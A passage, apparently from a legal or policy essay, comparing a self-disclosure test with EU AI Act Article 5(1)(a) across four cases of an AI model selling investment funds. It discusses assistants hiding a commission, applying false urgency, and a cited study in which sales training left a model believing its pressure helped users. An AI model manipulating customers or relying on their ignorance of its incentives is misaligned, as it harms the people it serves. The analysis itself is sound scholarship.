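| Sales training | May pass, because the assistant may take its pressure for helpful advice | Can apply, because nobody has to intend the manipulation |
| Imitation | May pass, because the assistant has no motive to hide | Can apply, unless the behaviour is incidental and the company took precautions |
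| Advice | Passes | Does not apply, because the message helps the customer make an informed decision |

In the *commission* case, the assistant can pass the disclosure test without revealing everything the firm wants to keep private. A deployer may have good reasons to keep its instructions confidential, and the assistant can respect that while declining to push Fund B or recommending it only to customers it suits. But it should not rely on the customer's ignorance of the commission to get the sale.

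The two standards differ most on *sales training*. The disclosure test depends on the assistant's view of its own motives, and training on sales could distort that view as well as the assistant's behaviour. A model that believed its pressure was for the user's good, as the one trained by Williams and colleagues appeared to, would be comfortable disclosing the pressure. Anthropic's ban on false urgency would still apply, but the assistant would have to recognise that the urgency was false.

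Whether Article 5(1)(a) applies depends heavily on harm, and not on the assistant's opinion of itself. If Fund B is only slightly more expensive than Fund A, the provision probably covers none of the four cases, not even the one in which the firm ordered the concealment. The customer would then have to rely on consumer law, under which a hidden commercial motive can be enough if it was likely to affect her choice.
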